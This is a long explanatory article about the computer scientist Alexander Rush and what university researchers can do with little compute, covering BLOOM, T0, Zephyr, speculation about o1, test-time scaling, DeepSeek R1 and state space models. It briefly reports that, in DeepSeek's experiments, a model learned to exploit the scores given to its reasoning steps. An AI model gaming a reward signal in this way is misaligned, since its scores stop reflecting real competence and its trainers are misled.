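# Alexander Rush on the place of academic research in the era of large models

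## The compute gap, and Rush's case for teaching and small code

Alexander Rush, who goes by Sasha, is a computer scientist who works on language models, programs that predict and produce text. He was a professor at Harvard and then at Cornell from 2016 to 2026. For about half of that time he also worked at Hugging Face, a company that makes open AI tools, and he later trained coding models at the company Cursor. His papers and software have won awards at conferences on language, machine learning, visualization and hardware, according to the biography in ICLR's *Office Hours* (2024). During his years as a professor, companies came to own most of the computing power behind AI research, and much of his public work bears on what universities can still do. His views are spread across interviews, slides, posts, papers and a good deal of code.

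### What training costs, and what a laboratory has

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, usually the most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) over a very large body of text. In post-training, more selective training shapes its behaviour or gives it a skill. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can run it, examine it and post-train it without paying for the pretraining. Most of this work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

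In 2024, Hewson Duffy wrote in The Harvard Crimson's *‘Hyped Just About Right’* that the largest models had cost a few million dollars in 2021 and now possibly cost more than $1 billion. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which began with a $500 million pledge, had ordered almost 400 top-end GPUs, enough for one of the largest clusters at any university, while Meta was buying 350,000 of the same chip.

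Few laboratories are as rich as that one. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use for an experiment (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). The typical answer was four GPUs for some days at a time. 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The sample is small, and the team recruited it by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack.

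The same team then estimated what such machines can do by timing a few training steps and extrapolating, and the results were better than most academics assumed. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, would need 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best combination of known speed-ups. The paper's title comes from two other ways to train the same model. About $130,000 of newer GPUs would finish in eight days, and $4,000 of desktop cards would take 108. But a billion parameters is small. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version would take the four A100s 170 days, and it too was far from the frontier models of 2024.

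A larger, later count gives the same number of GPUs. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 accepted conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models and found a median of four GPUs per paper. This figure is uncertain because only about one paper in six gave a GPU count, and when the team asked authors directly, 46% of those it could compare had used more than they published. Still, only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining, the one stage where authors reported using significantly more GPUs. Most published research on large models seems to be within a university's means, but the compute gap keeps universities from making the models themselves.

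Large-scale model research keeps moving further out of academics' reach. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the compute behind notable models doubles roughly every five months, which is more than fivefold a year. In 2024 industry made nearly 90% of those models, and the research group Epoch AI could identify none from academia. For the compute available to academics, Allen and Taufer still rely on survey figures from 2024. Public funding helps a little. A pilot for a national AI research resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the resource.

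### Five hundred lines of code

In *Podcast episode*, Chris Potts (2022) interviewed Rush that October for a Stanford course on language understanding. Rush recalled that when he was a student, a serious library took an international collaboration of dozens of people. After deep learning arrived, from about 2014 to 2018, a small group could write the tools that everyone used. Some 500 lines of good code could make a state-of-the-art library, with perhaps a couple of hours' more work than ordinary research code. Rush and four colleagues published OpenNMT, a machine translation toolkit, during this period, in 2017.

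By 2022 Rush would not recommend that graduate students write production code. Deep learning engineering had become a career at companies, and the people doing it were so good that he did not try to compete with them. But he called the situation "very cyclic". Image-generating diffusion models had just made it possible again to build impressive things with very little code, and he thought a student who saw such a chance should leap on it.

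What Rush did instead was to take the working core out of a large project and explain it. The best-known case is a blog post, which Rush (2018), in *The Annotated Transformer*, built from his OpenNMT code. The Transformer is the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and on which most large language models now rest. Its central operation is attention, by which each position in a text draws on the other positions. Every position produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies a query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives a score for every pair of positions. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax function) and uses them to average the values. For a whole text at once:

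$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d*ₖ is the length of a key. Dividing the scores by the square root of *d*ₖ stops them from growing with that length. Attention computes a score for every pair of positions, so a text twice as long needs four times as many scores.

The post reprints nearly all of the 2017 paper, with Rush's comments and 400 lines of running code between the paragraphs. Rush told Potts that Google's own release was powerful but so entangled with the company's infrastructure that people struggled to find the details in it. His comments point out some details that mattered a great deal. He noted next to the line that sets the network's starting values that this step "was important from their code", and he warned readers beside the learning rate schedule that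 they needed exactly this setup.

The 400 lines support his memory of the window, but they leave out four features that OpenNMT had, including the splitting of words into fragments and a better search for the final translation. With them, OpenNMT scored 26.9 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, for English to German, against 28.4 for the largest model in the original paper. A few hundred lines were therefore enough to implement the idea, but not to build a competitive system. Google's team had trained that record-setting model in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. Many university groups in the 2024 survey could have matched that hardware, though later models needed more than university laboratories had.

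The stated purpose of *The Annotated Transformer* was replication. In the workshop version, Rush (2018) argued that a result students cannot reproduce is a teaching problem as well as a scientific one, and he hoped other researchers would present new results in the same way. Four years later he was less enthusiastic about the idea. He told Potts that code goes out of date and reflects the conventions of whichever library it uses, so it would be enough to put mathematics in the paper and code in an appendix. This happened to his own post, which Harvard NLP updated because PyTorch, the library it uses, had changed.

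### Puzzles from the homework pile

Rush's exercises for students grew out of grading in a large undergraduate course. He found it "disturbing" how many errors came from mixing up the dimensions of tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that hold the numbers in a neural network. Students tried one arrangement after another until something ran. Half the time the answer was right but full of redundant steps, which nobody pointed out because the code passed the tests.

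In *Tensor Puzzles*, Rush and Treviso turned this into a game of 21 exercises. In each, the player reimplements one function from a standard library in a single line of under 80 characters, using only arithmetic, comparison, indexing, matrix multiplication and the answers to earlier puzzles. The solution nearly always depends on broadcasting, the rule for combining arrays of different shapes. The library aligns the shapes from the right, treats a missing dimension as size 1, and stretches any dimension of size 1 to match the corresponding dimension of the other array.

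The sixth puzzle asks for a square table with ones on and above the diagonal and zeros below. For size three, take the numbers 0, 1, 2 as an array of shape (3,). Indexing turns a copy of it into a column of shape (3, 1). Ask where the column is less than or equal to the row, and both stretch to shape (3, 3):

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}\le\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

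Swapping the two sides leaves the shapes compatible, and the program still runs without error, but the ones land on and below the diagonal. This kind of mistake ruins a Transformer, because during training each position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. The code in *The Annotated Transformer* enforces this with a triangle of ones on and below the diagonal. Flipping that triangle gives each position access to the word it has to predict, so the model learns to copy and its training score looks excellent. Rush's longer-term remedy was to name dimensions so that a program could catch the confusion, and PyTorch adopted a version of the idea.

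The puzzles came out of a bigger teaching project. In *MiniTorch* (Rush and Gao, 2020), students in a Cornell Tech course on machine learning engineering rebuild PyTorch in plain Python. The modules run from programming basics through automatic differentiation (the method for working out how to adjust each of a network's parameters), tensors and efficiency to working networks. The finished library is slow, but it can run real PyTorch code with small changes. The course needs hardly any computing power, which is still useful. Educators at the roundtables behind *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) complained that even where a university has a computing centre, researchers use most of it and classes compete for what is left.

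Others have since taken the same approach. In *TinyTorch* (2026), a 20-module course, students build a PyTorch-compatible framework from scratch. The rationale is that people who can derive the mathematics often cannot explain how a framework carries it out. Teaching material goes out of date, however. Rush made his GPU Puzzles for MiniTorch when there was little else for beginners, and in cgadski's 2024 Hacker News thread, *GPU Puzzles*, he called them a good first step that would "no longer get you to the goal line".

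### The fast operation and the clever model

The last of those exercises is matrix multiplication. Rush told Potts that anyone who uses these models should understand why it runs so fast, which he called one of the most important facts about the world right now.

Each number in the product of two matrices comes from a row of one and a column of the other. Two 8-by-8 matrices produce 64 such numbers, and a naive program fetches 16 inputs from the GPU's main memory for each. Most of those fetches are repeats, because eight results share each row, and fetching is slow compared with arithmetic. In *GPU Puzzles*, Rush has the reader write an efficient version, in which a group of threads (the GPU's parallel workers) copies a block of each matrix into a small, fast shared memory, uses those blocks for all the group's results, and then moves on to the next ones. With 3-by-3 blocks, each thread makes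 6 fetches instead of 16, and larger blocks save more.

Attention is mostly matrix multiplication. It multiplies *Q* by *K*, then the weights by *V*. This made Rush suspicious of the talks he kept hearing that described Transformers as smart and compared attention to human intuition. He could not prove them wrong, but he thought it would be "a real coincidence" if the architecture that runs fastest on the hardware were also the smartest.

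"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) gives him some support. It compares dot-product attention with an older, additive kind. The two performed similarly with short keys, but additive attention did better with long ones unless the dot products were rescaled. The paper uses dot-product attention because optimized matrix multiplication lets it run much faster and use less memory, and adds the square root to correct its weakness with long keys. This comparison covers only two kinds of attention, so it leaves open whether attention beats designs that do without it.

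Potts suggested the opposite, that many simple parallel operations, flexibly pooled, may just be a good way to get along in this universe, in which case the match between chip and model is no accident. Rush found the idea interesting but did not see how anyone could test it, and he admitted that he did not know which way the causation ran. His argument is therefore that, because the Transformer's success came together with its speed, nobody can credit the design alone until slower or stranger designs have had comparable effort. They may never get it, since chip makers build for the model that already works, which makes every rival harder to try. If the fit with current chips explains much of the Transformer's lead, a university group with four GPUs has a reason to look for an alternative, and Rush had made a public bet with the researcher Jonathan Frankle that one would turn up.

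### Credit and upkeep

Writing posts, puzzles and libraries takes time that a young professor is supposed to spend on papers and grants. Rush called his habit "a pathology" that almost always got in the way of grant-writing, and when he was applying for faculty jobs, people discouraged him from work that was not directly academic. He liked Cornell Tech's tenure process because it explicitly counts outside engagement, and the school collects letters from people who use, for instance, a candidate's open-source tools. He had also found other ways to get academic credit for this work, through the demonstration tracks at language conferences, which accept software, and through his teaching statements, which included projects he had built for classes.

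It is hard to say how common such arrangements are. Hao and colleagues found that only 1.5% of the papers they classified presented toolkits or infrastructure, which might mean that the rewards are poor or that most toolkits never become papers. Potts worried about citations, which academic careers depend on, and admitted that he had been better at citing Hugging Face's library than PyTorch.

Rush thought maintaining the software was the bigger problem. Hugging Face was a startup, PyTorch was then run within Facebook, and probably few people worked day to day on tools that benefited the whole world. He asked what would keep the tools running but offered no answer. Three years later, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) still listed sustained support for the people who write and maintain research software among science's needs,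 and suggested that universities hire engineers for this work.

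## Rebuilding closed models in the open, 2021 to 2025

While at Hugging Face, Rush joined several attempts to rebuild companies' closed models in the open. The largest was BigScience, a collaboration that Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing formed around a government grant of supercomputer time. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that the project had more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, hundreds of whom contributed directly to its releases.

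### T0 and BLOOM

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's service. It could attempt a task from a description alone. One explanation was that web text already contains many ready-made tasks, such as pages of trivia questions with answers. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) tested whether deliberately training a much smaller model on such tasks would give it the same ability. Rush was the paper's last author.

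The team rewrote examples from existing datasets as requests in plain English. Some datasets, for instance, contain pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second. A template turns each pair into a question with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the possible answers. Thirty-six contributors at 24 institutions wrote prompts in many styles, and the public collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The team then fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model on part of this collection. It excluded four kinds of task from the training, including the sentence-pair questions.

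The resulting model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four kinds of task it had not been trained on, at about a sixteenth of the size. The same T5 model without the extra training did worse than T0 on all 11. GPT-3's published scores came from one prompt per dataset, while T0's were medians over many. When the team tried ten prompts for one dataset on GPT-3, nine gave results close to random guessing, so the comparison probably did not favour T0. Most of these tests ask a model to choose among given answers, so they are weak evidence of how well it handles open-ended writing. Google donated the computing time for training.

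BLOOM, the attempt to match GPT-3's full size, has 176 billion parameters and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took about three and a half months on 384 A100 GPUs of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours. A typical academic laboratory has four GPUs and would need about 31 years to run that many GPU-hours. One or two GPUs failed every week, so the team kept four spare machines of eight GPUs each and saved its progress every three hours. It used a fairly standard Transformer and ruled out designs that lacked widely used code or had done poorly on language. Fine-tuning BLOOM with T0's recipe, extended to 46 languages, improved its results.

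Rush, whom the paper lists as a major contributor, told Potts in 2022 that training at this scale "might just be outside the scope of something academics can do". He thought it was very important that large companies not be the only ones able to do it, and he valued BigScience as an organisation between universities and large companies. Potts asked what was stopping universities, since they had the talent. Rush was not sure. He said the computing time was worth a lot of money, though not an impossible amount, and agreed there was "no inherent reason" academia could not do it. He thought the main obstacles were gathering the compute and getting the organisations to work together.

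Potts doubted that academics should want to rebuild closed models. A Stanford centre had set out to build its own GPT-3 and concluded that this was not the best use of its time. He said a doctoral student should not spend a whole PhD looking after a training run. When only OpenAI had such models, he had wanted someone, ideally a university, to counter it, but by 2022 there were several open ones. Rush asked whether some organisation would have to train a bigger open model every year if the closed ones kept growing. Copying the closed models would take large, high-quality datasets as well as compute.

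BigScience's funders did not keep up that pace. Lucie 7B, an open multilingual model later trained on the Jean Zay supercomputer, has about 1/25 as many parameters as BLOOM (*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, 2026). Companies, led by Meta with its Llama series, released the larger open-weight models.

### Zephyr and the missing data

Once companies gave away pretrained models, a small team could work on post-training alone. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, a Hugging Face team that included Rush, turned a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral into a chatbot without any new human labelling. They did it by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another:

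1. They fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The full set had 1.47 million, but training on all of it produced odd capitalisation and answers that began with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences".
2. They took 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different models and GPT-4's scores for those answers. For each prompt they kept the best answer and a random one of the other three.
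3. They trained the model to prefer the better answer of each pair, with a method called direct preference optimization.

The last step maximises this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> the better answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the worse one. π is the model's probability for an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made after step 1. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β (here 0.1) controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Training therefore makes the better answer more likely, relative to the copy, than the worse one. It takes little compute because the model does not have to generate new text during training. Runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

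| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench (1–10) | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.7 |
| WizardLM | 70 billion | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.3 |

All of these models are long out of date, but in October 2023 it was striking that Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, outscored Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The scores need some care because GPT-4 graded the test and Zephyr had learned from GPT-4's preferences. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics and coding, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 61 against the Llama model's 70. The team did not examine safety. With Zephyr, the team showed that a few GPUs were enough to train a good chatbot once companies had supplied the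 base model and the teacher models.

In September 2024, Rush said on Cornell Keynotes' *AI Today* that nobody really knew what "open source" meant for a language model. Llama would not qualify under the traditional definition, he said, because Meta released the weights but little of what had produced them. Source code is the valuable part of ordinary software, but the code that runs a language model is under a thousand lines and had changed little since *The Annotated Transformer*. Training code is harder, but Rush thought the real secret was the data, meaning the pretraining text and the expensive human-written answers that teach a model to respond helpfully. Companies released neither, so nobody outside could rebuild their models from scratch.

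Rush thought that training at the largest scale might stay beyond open consortia even if they knew every detail. He put Llama 3 at 16,000 GPUs and around $100 million. Knowing the training data would still help people judge whether to trust a test score. If the training text included the test questions, which researchers call contamination, a model may be recalling answers when it appears to reason, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. The possibility of contamination also weakens his estimate, in the same conversation, that the best open models had nearly reached GPT-4's original level on many benchmarks after about a year.

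### Four guesses about o1

That month OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its accuracy on hard mathematics rose with test-time compute, the computation a model uses to produce an answer. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training reinforces those that earn a reward, but it gave few details. Late in 2024 Rush and Ritter tried to work out the rest in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, using published papers, conversations with experts and social media rumours.

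Rush and Ritter assumed an automatic verifier, a program that returns 1 if a final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For mathematics, it can compare the answer's text with the known answer, and for code, it can run a set of tests. The verifier is needed only during training. Because it checks only the final answer, the model has to learn good reasoning from that signal alone. Rush and Ritter had four "suspects" for how this was done.

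In guess and check, the model writes many chains of thought for each problem, the verifier discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. Suppose the problems are multiplications like 17 × 24. In 20 of 100 attempts, the model splits the multiplication into parts (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408). This works 90% of the time, so 18 are right. In the other 80, it answers immediately and is right 10% of the time, so 8 are right. The verifier keeps 26 chains, and 18 of them, or 69%, use the careful method. If the model learns to imitate this mixture, and each method stays as reliable as before, its accuracy rises from 26% to 65%. A second round raises it to 86%, without anyone telling the model which method is better.

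The eight lucky guesses also went into the training set, and the model can't be rewarded for a method it never tries. Rush and Ritter considered guess and check extremely simple, easy to scale and successful in earlier work. But they saw no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself, and they considered it an inefficient way to search.

**Process rewards** come from a second model that scores each step, so that good partial solutions stand out early. The scores can be based on the verifier: the model finishes a partial chain ten times, and the verifier checks how many of the endings are correct. A chain that has reached 340 + 68 might end correctly nine times out of ten and score 0.9, while one that contains 17 × 4 = 58 would score close to zero. Earlier studies had found that such guidance helps, but it was unclear whether it would be enough for planning. Also, o1 seemed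 to produce a single stream of text, so the solver and the scorer would somehow have to be combined.

**Search.** AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess by playing against itself with the help of a search through possible moves, then training on the results. A language model could do the same with reasoning steps. One version chooses which step to explore next by the largest value of

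$$\frac{w}{N} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where *w* counts the successes that followed from a step, *N* the visits to it and *N*<sub>parent</sub> the visits to the step before. The first term favours steps that have worked and the second favours steps that the search has neglected, with α setting the balance. AlphaZero was a famous success, and the method can absorb a great deal of training compute. But it is complicated, keeping many unfinished solutions open is costly, and OpenAI's comments pointed away from it.

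**Learning to correct.** The model trains on text that contains mistakes followed by corrections, such as a chain of thought that gives 58 and then corrects it to 68. This text can come from pairs of similar chains, or from a search tree flattened into one sequence with the dead ends left in. This approach would explain why o1 backtracks, and it needs only one model at test time. But the training is complex, and there was little evidence that it worked. The model may learn to ignore the first attempt, or the mistakes in the training text may differ from the ones it actually makes.

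The slides do not rank the four, but according to *o1 a technical primer*, Rush thought something with process rewards was the most likely. Nathan Lambert soon used the list in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* to argue that o1 did not need explicit search, and Isola (2024) drew on the talk for a new lecture in MIT's deep learning course.

One slide on replication reads "Critical to have open-source versions", with a note that these might not look the same as OpenAI's. According to *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling (o1)*, Deciphr AI's machine-made notes of the talk, Rush also tells the open-source community to get better at building large reinforcement learning systems.

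### Small models with more attempts

Rush then helped test one of these ideas with open models. DeepMind had reported that extra computation at test time could let a small model rival a larger one, but had released no code. Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Rush rebuilt the experiment and published it through Hugging Face in December 2024 as *Scaling test-time compute with open models*. They gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 500 competition-style mathematics problems, allowed it up to 256 attempts at each, and compared ways of choosing an answer.

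Taking the most common answer helped, but the gains levelled off after about 64 attempts. Beam search did much better. It uses a process reward model to score partial solutions after every step, then drops the weak ones and extends the strong ones in several directions. With 16 attempts it did as well as choosing the best-scored of 256 finished solutions, and with 32 it matched the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The small model reached nearly 55%, whereas Meta had reported 30.6% for single answers. When the team chose the best search method for each level of difficulty, a 3-billion-parameter model outperformed the 70-billion one.

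These results are less efficient than they sound. The scoring model had 8 billion parameters, so the 1-billion model and its scorer together took up more memory than the 8-billion model they were meant to match. Thirty-two attempts with both would need roughly 36 times the arithmetic of one answer from the larger model. The 3-billion model and its scorer use less memory than a 70-billion model, which matters to a laboratory that cannot load the larger one, but 256 attempts need about 40 times the arithmetic. *Reproduce the inference time scaling exp* (2024), an independent rerun, confirmed that more attempts help, but also found that a larger model of the right size can be more accurate with the same computation or less.

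The post was probably most useful for its code and practical warnings. The team lost days to two faults in how it formatted the model's input. One, a duplicated start marker, ruined the accuracy even though the text still looked mostly sensible. But the experiment only searched with existing models and did not train one to reason as o1 did.

### DeepSeek R1 and after

The Chinese company DeepSeek did that in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as o1. DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, which it trained from its own base model by reinforcement learning, without first giving it worked examples. Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *On DeepSeek’s r1* that the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for marking off its thinking from its answer. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so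 for R1 the company added a small set of example solutions and several more stages of training.

Guess and check had come closest. In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland, who wrote the o1 primer, concluded that the simplest approach, without process rewards or tree search, might have been the answer all along. DeepSeek had tried both. According to reading notes on its paper, *DeepSeek R1 Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, they failed because steps were hard to define and label, the model learned to exploit the step scores, and the value model for the search was hard to train. If the primer is right about which method Rush favoured, he picked one that DeepSeek abandoned.

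R1's training does not exactly match guess and check as the slides describe it, which discards failed attempts, because reinforcement learning can also make those attempts less likely. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so R1 shows only that a simple method was sufficient. R1-Zero's text included checks of its own work, which answered the main objection on the slides, at least as far as behaviour goes. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati warned against taking such text as proof of thinking, since nobody really understands how the models work inside.

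Rush was right that an open version was possible and might look different, but DeepSeek, a company with its own large base model, built it. DeepSeek released the weights and explained the method but did not release the training data, so the version was open only in the limited sense Rush had described in September.

Universities contributed both before and after R1. Groups at Stanford had produced some of the work on Rush and Ritter's list, including an early guess-and-check method and the idea of flattening a search tree into text. Soon after R1, a team mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 1,000 worked problems. The resulting model beat an early version of o1 by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Making it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped raised its score on one contest from 50%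 to 57%. The research was cheap and informative, and like Zephyr it needed a company's pretrained model.

Rush also asked who would train the next big open model, and so far companies have done so. He said on Cornell Keynotes in 2024 that many smaller companies had stopped pretraining as the cost rose, and that those still giving large models away seemed to have their own reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, had written that Apple's charges on Meta's apps made him determined not to depend on another company again. Rush did not know whether Meta would keep paying, since each generation of models seemed to cost exponentially more than the last.

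## Architecture, efficiency and scaling research on a small budget

BLOOM, Zephyr and the o1 experiments all used Transformers because each project aimed to match something a company had already built. Rush also hoped that a small laboratory would find a different design. That hope motivated his bet with Jonathan Frankle, a Harvard professor who also worked at MosaicML, which helped others train models.

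### The bet

According to Manifold's prediction market on the wager, *Is attention all you need?*, the proposition is that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks. Frankle bet for this proposition and Rush against it. The proposition does not define "Transformer-like".

Rush told Potts that he was led to it partly by S4, a new kind of model from Albert Gu and colleagues at Stanford that was doing well on some tasks and looked very different from a Transformer. He was also writing a talk for a student conference about what had changed in Transformers over five years. He went back to *The Annotated Transformer* and concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important had changed. The progress had come from datasets and pretraining, and code from 2017 was still close to what people were running.

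Rush said the bet was as much about "the sociology of science" as about language processing. He wanted to believe that someone like Gu, in a lab with a relatively small budget, could come up with something radically new. But by October 2022 he expected to lose. A very large training run takes years of planning, so the people in charge avoid major changes even when a better design may exist. The loop between chips and the Transformer also reduced his chances of winning. Rush thought this loop was bad in the long term, though possibly the fastest way to larger models in the short term.

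Frankle argued mostly from history. He told Latent Space in 2023 that recurrent networks, the previous standard for language, had lasted for decades and that real improvements in architecture are very hard to find. MosaicML had also tried many promising papers that did not hold up. When it built a model that could read 65,000 tokens, it used ordinary attention, with all the computation that requires, because that was known to work. Rush expected to lose the bet because of this kind of caution.

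Frankle had seen the hardware problem in his own research. As a student, he found that a network can still work with most of its weights set to zero. He began those experiments on a laptop and had to beg for a single GPU. The idea became famous, but standard chips process a matrix with many scattered zeros no faster than one with none, and MosaicML did not pursue it. His colleague Abhinav Venigalla said that popular models always run fast on today's hardware, because nobody would have developed a slow one. Both sides of the bet therefore agreed that good ideas can fail for reasons that have little to do with their quality, but they disagreed about whether one would succeed anyway.

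### A running summary instead of a lookup

S4 is a state space model. It moves through the text one position at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, the state *h*:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

Here *x*ₜ is the input at position *t* and *y*ₜ is the output. *A* sets how much of the old state is kept, *B* sets how the new input enters the state, and *C* sets how the output is read from it. Suppose the state is a single number, with *A* = 0.5 and *B* = *C* = 1. An input of 4 followed by zeros gives the outputs 4, 2, 1 and so on, because the effect of the first input halves at each step.

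Older recurrent networks work in a similar way, but they are slow to train because each step has to wait for the one before. A state space model avoids the wait because its update contains only multiplication and addition. Lecture slides from UBC write out the steps, and the third output is

$$y_3 = CA^2B\,x_1 + CAB\,x_2 + CB\,x_3$$

A program can work out the multipliers *CB*, *CAB*, *CA*²*B* and so on in advance and apply them to the whole text at once. But multiplying by *A* repeatedly can make the effect of earlier text vanish or grow out of control. Over a thousand steps, 0.99 shrinks to 0.00004 and 1.01 grows to about 21,000. S4 prevents this by restricting *A* to a special form with carefully chosen starting values.

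The savings depend on the length of the text. The table is for one layer of a model that represents each token by 4,096 numbers, called "channels", and shows the number of multiplications per channel. The state has 16 entries per channel.

| Multiplications per channel | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 million | 10 billion |
| State space model | 48,000 | 4.8 million |
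| Rest of a Transformer layer | 49 million | 4.9 billion |

Attention accounts for about 2% of the layer's arithmetic at 1,000 tokens and about two thirds at 100,000, so replacing it saves little computation unless the text is long. When generating text, a Transformer also stores a key and a value for every earlier token, which in the plainest version comes to 200,000 numbers per channel after 100,000 tokens. The state space model still stores only 16 per channel. However, everything it will need later has to fit into those 16 numbers, while attention can look up an exact name or phrase from earlier in the text.

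Another weakness of S4 is that the multiplier connecting the third word to the first is *CA*²*B* whatever the words are, whereas attention computes the connection from the words themselves. The abstract of Rush's 2023 MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, calls such methods "static" and leaves open whether attention was central to the success of pretraining. In December 2023 Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, in which *B*, *C* and the rate of forgetting depend on the current input, so the model can store a name and skip a filler word. Because the multipliers are no longer fixed in advance, Gu and Dao had to write special GPU code to keep training fast. That month, Interconnects' *State-space LLMs* reported that many people now thought it was time to take designs without attention more seriously.

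Rush seems to have kept his expectations for alternative architectures low, although he put them first among the research areas on his homepage. The outline of The Gradient Podcast's *Sasha Rush* (2024) lists state space models under "5% bets".

### What his group built

Junxiong Wang, Jing Nathan Yan, Gu and Rush tested the static kind in *Pretraining Without Attention* (2022). They trained their model, BiGS, on the same task as BERT, Google's 2018 model, which learns by filling in words hidden from a text. BERT uses context from both directions, so BiGS runs one state space layer forwards and another backwards and multiplies the results. It never compares two words directly. BiGS still matched BERT's average score on GLUE, a standard set of language understanding tests, and the team could extend it to texts of 4,096 tokens without approximations. This was good evidence that attention is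 not necessary for this kind of pretraining, although BERT was by then four years old and much smaller than GPT-3.

*MambaByte* (2024), by Wang, Tushaar Gangavarapu, Yan and Rush, applied a state space model to a problem where long sequences are unavoidable. Most language models read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which makes them fragile when a word is misspelled. Reading single bytes avoids this vocabulary but makes English text roughly four times as long. Attention then needs sixteen times as many scores, while a state space model needs four times as many updates. MambaByte was competitive with token-based Transformers and performed better on noisy text. Writing one byte at a time is slow, so the team had a smaller token-based model draft text for MambaByte to check, which made generation 2.6 times faster.

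Both of these projects trained models from scratch, and a university can do that only at small sizes. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), by Wang, Daniele Paliotta, Avner May, Rush and Dao, got around the limit by converting a Transformer that a company had already trained. The conversion relies on a similarity between the two designs. Without the softmax, the output of attention at position *t* is a sum over earlier positions *s* of (*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ)*v*ₛ. The query *q*ₜ is the same in every term, so it can be taken outside the sum, and what remains is a running total:

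$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{T}, \qquad y_t^{T} = q_t^{T} S_t$$

This is a state space model that never forgets. The key corresponds to *B*, the value to the input, and the query to *C*. The team therefore copied the weights that produce keys, values and queries into the matching parts of a Mamba layer, and kept the rest of the Transformer. Only the parts that control forgetting started from scratch. The team then trained the new model to imitate the original Transformer, and finished with the preference method used for Zephyr.

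A converted model that kept a quarter of the attention layers performed about as well as the original on chat tests, and it beat open hybrid models trained from scratch on trillions of tokens. Each conversion took less than five days on eight A100s, or under 1,000 GPU-hours, compared with more than a million for BLOOM. It used about 20 billion tokens of text, whereas Meta had used some 15 trillion to pretrain Llama 3. A laboratory with four A100s could do the conversion in ten days.

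This is probably the best example in the group's architecture work of what researchers can do on a small budget, although it depends completely on Meta's pretrained Transformer, which supplied the converted model's knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that most attention layers can be replaced after pretraining, but it can't show that a hybrid trained from the start would have learned as much. Chat tests are also a lenient measure because they seldom require exact recall of distant text, where attention is strongest.

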